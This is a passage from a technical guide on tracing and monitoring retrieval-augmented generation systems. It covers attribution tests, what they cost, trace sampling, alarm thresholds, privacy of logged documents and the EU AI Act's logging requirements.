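| RAG-E's Shapley estimates | Up to 100 | 40 bytes | Probabilities for a supplied answer | Engineer | Find the document, including copies |
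| Attention shares | 0 or 1 | 20 bytes | White-box access | Machine-learning specialist | Notice some poisoning; suggest documents to test |
| Hidden-state probe | 0 or 1 | A few bytes | White-box access | Machine-learning specialist | Notice unsupported answers or poisoning, depending on its training |

The source record is useful for more of the jobs than the other signals in the table, and it requires no extra run. The signals that need white-box access take little storage but are the hardest to explain to a customer or manager. A support employee can act on "this figure comes from a November promotion" without training, but interpreting an attention share of 0.70 requires knowing what shares are normal for that model and type of question.

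Leave-one-out takes one run per document. RAG-E's sampling rule takes $\min(2^n, 10n)$ runs for $n$ documents, which is 100 runs for ten documents and 32 for the shop's five passages, enough to cover every subset of the five. If the shop had ten passages per request, testing 100,000 requests would add a million runs with leave-one-out and ten million with RAG-E. Testing only 200 alarms would add 2,000 runs with leave-one-out and 20,000 with RAG-E.

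Some of these runs take less computation than the first answer, because a model can reuse its stored work when a prompt begins with the same text as an earlier one. If passage 10 is removed, the model can reuse its work on the first nine, but if passage 1 is removed, it has to process the other nine again. With ten passages of equal length, the average leave-one-out run processes 4.5 passages instead of nine.

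Suppliers often charge less for reused tokens, but not all suppliers count these tokens the same way. Holloran explains that OpenAI includes them in its input count, while Anthropic leaves them out and reports them separately. If 3,000 of a rerun's 4,000 input tokens are reused, OpenAI's count would be 4,000 and Anthropic's 1,000. An operator who compares the two counts directly would misjudge what the tests cost.

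Waiting time also matters if a check has to finish before the customer sees the answer. In the LatentAudit tests by Yu and colleagues, comparing an answer with ten further samples took about 28.5 seconds, more than five times as long as the GPT-4o judge. Generating the samples in parallel would shorten the wait but not lower the cost.

### Every request, a sample and the alarms

These costs suggest keeping a small record of every request, running more demanding checks on a sample, and doing a full analysis after an alarm. The small record is the laptop trace without the passage texts. It takes a few kilobytes, so 100,000 requests take a few hundred megabytes. The automatic checks on every request, such as comparing the figures in the passages, applying the source rules and recording the top retrieval score, should take almost no computation.

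Operators often save storage by keeping a random sample of traces, but this works badly for rare failures. If 100 of 100,000 requests are corrupted and an operator keeps 1% of traces, it should expect to keep one corrupted case, and there is a 37% chance that it keeps none. When a customer complains about a request, there is a 99% chance that its trace was not kept.

Common tracing software may also decide too early which traces to keep. Holloran explains that a sampler can use only the fields available when a span starts, such as the type of operation and the supplier. The retrieval scores and the answer don't exist yet, so it can't favour suspicious requests. Tail sampling avoids this by waiting until the trace is complete, but it has to hold every trace in memory in the meantime. OpenTelemetry's conventions also allow software that saves prompts and answers elsewhere, and recommend running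 it whether or not the sampler keeps the trace.

The sample is for checks that take too much compute or staff time to run on every request, such as a judge model, attention shares and employee review. With a random 1% sample, the shop would review 1,000 requests. If 20 of them have wrong answers, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of roughly 1.1% to 2.9%. The shop needs this estimate to calculate the precision of any alarm, and no automatic check provides it.

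The shop will probably also want to review every flagged request, in which case it has to weight the results. Suppose its checks flag 500 of 100,000 requests, and it reviews all 500 plus a sample of 995 from the other 99,500. Reviewers find 50 wrong answers among the flagged requests and 15 in the sample. Each wrong answer in the sample represents 100 among the unflagged requests, so the estimated total is 50 + 1,500 = 1,550, or 1.55% of all requests. Dividing the 65 wrong answers by the 1,495 reviews without weighting would give 4.3%. This is why the laptop trace includes the request's chance of being selected for review.

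After an alarm or a complaint, the engineer first looks at the passages and their sources, and tests the effect of removing passages only if the cause is still unclear. RAG-E needs more runs, so it is worth using only when several documents may have contributed to the effect and simpler removal tests haven't separated their contributions.

### Thresholds and the number of alarms

The trace should contain each check's score as well as whether it raised an alarm. The shop can then apply a proposed threshold to last month's records and count the alarms before adopting it. Without the scores, the shop would have to rerun the check on every one of those requests.

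The number of alarms the staff can review limits how low the threshold can be. Suppose the shop handles 10,000 requests a day and its staff can review 20 alarms. The threshold then has to be one that only 0.2% of recent requests exceeded. If ten requests a day are corrupted, half of the 20 alarms will be false even if the check catches all ten.

Several checks together can exceed this limit even when each one looks acceptable on its own. Five independent checks, each with a false positive rate of 1%, would flag 4.9% of clean requests, or about 490 a day. The shop should combine the checks into one score, or require two to agree, and set the threshold on the combined result. It can also group alarms by passage, so that a reviewer sees 40 alarms from the same passage as one case.

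Yu and colleagues tested how much LatentAudit's threshold depends on the examples used to set it. They resampled their calibration set 200 times and recomputed the threshold each time. The resulting F1 had a standard deviation of 0.019 on PubMedQA and 0.024 on HotpotQA, so the choice of examples made little difference.

That stability may not extend to the much stricter thresholds that rare corruption requires. A balanced set of 200 examples has 100 clean ones, so at a 1% false positive rate only one clean example is above the threshold. The log is a better source for setting strict thresholds. If nearly all live requests are clean, the share above a threshold is close to the false positive rate, so at a 1% rate about 1,000 of 100,000 requests would be above it.

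A threshold becomes unreliable when the component that produces its scores changes. Because the trace includes each component's version, the shop can plot the daily share of alarms by version and see when a jump began. It should then set the threshold again, using only requests made after the change.

### Models behind a commercial interface

If the shop accesses its generator through a commercial API, it can still save most of the trace and run leave-one-out tests. For attention shares, it needs to run the saved prompt and answer once through a smaller open model as a stand-in. It can do this overnight on the sample.

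The supplier can't withdraw a stand-in, and the stand-in's scores remain comparable from year to year. But those scores won't reflect a change in the commercial model, so the shop still needs its fixed test questions to notice one. The trace should name the stand-in next to each score, so that nobody later mistakes the score for a measurement of the generator.

To test whether the stand-in is useful, the shop could take 100 reviewed errors with ten passages each and count how often the passage that the stand-in ranks first is the one whose removal changes the commercial model's answer. Guessing would match in about ten cases. A stand-in that matches in 70 will often save the engineer several runs, but one that matches in 15 is little better than testing the passages in any order.

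### Documents copied into the log

Logging full prompts also copies the documents in them. Suppose a company's internal assistant lets managers search salary reviews, and the search software checks that a manager is allowed to read a review before passing its text to the generator. If the log stores the full prompt, every engineer with access to the log can read the review, and that copy may remain after the company deletes the original.

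OpenTelemetry's conventions leave out prompts and answers by default for reasons like these. Holloran adds that a tracing supplier probably has looser access controls than the operator's own database. Cloudflare's gateway, which passes requests on to models, exports full prompts and answers, along with any user identifiers the operator has attached. An operator who connects such a service to an outside tracing tool should check what it sends before using it with private documents. Sending passages to an outside judge model for a groundedness check raises the same problem.

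The conventions give the operator three options: record no content, record it in the trace, or store it separately and put a reference in the trace. They recommend separate storage for production systems with sensitive data or heavy traffic, because the operator can then give fewer people access to the content. The shop's passage archive works this way. It can copy each document's access rights from the original, and deleting a passage from the archive removes it from every trace at once.

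Hashes give less protection than they appear to, because a program can hash every possible ten-digit telephone number and find the one that matches. The shop can prevent this by including a secret key in the hash. Stored hidden states and embeddings aren't anonymous either, since they can reveal much of the text that produced them.

Wang advises operators to write down their rules before they turn on content recording, including who may read the content and how long they will keep it. In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation also forbids keeping personal data for longer than its purpose requires. The shop might keep questions and passage texts for three months, since most complaints arrive by then, and keep scores, versions and hashes for a year. After three months, an engineer could still see which requests retrieved a particular page but could no longer rebuild their prompts.

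### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has logging rules for systems it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI used for certain purposes listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants, and AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices. A RAG system that helps an employer compare applicants could therefore be high-risk, though an assistant that answers questions about laptop returns normally would not be.

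artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12* gives the start dates as December 2, 2027, for high-risk systems under Annex III and August 2, 2028, for those under Annex I. From then on, such a system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must cover events that help to identify risks and substantial changes to the system, to support the provider's monitoring after sale, and to let the organisation using the system monitor its operation.

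Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, with a minimum of six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for organisations that use the system. Other laws, especially data protection laws, can change these periods.

Article 12 doesn't mention retrieved passages, retrieval scores or attention. It is more specific only for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in camera footage by their face. Logs for those systems must include the start and end of each use, the reference database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. For a RAG system, the closest equivalent of the reference database is the index version, but the Act doesn't explicitly require an operator to log it.

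Engineers therefore have to decide which events are relevant. aai-institute's *Record-Keeping*, an engineering guide to the Act, links the article's aims to logging each use of the model, checking for drift, and giving datasets unique identifiers. A trace like the shop's would cover most of this. An operator could reasonably argue that the log should also include the retrieved passages, because the input and output alone may not reveal the risk when a system gives dangerous advice based on a false document.

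*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that even detailed system logs are insufficient when people and AI work together. It attributes many serious failures to unclear roles or to oversight that nobody carried out. No court has confirmed the paper's reading of the Act, but the extra record is small. For each alarm, the shop could log who reviewed it, what that person decided and whether anyone corrected the page.
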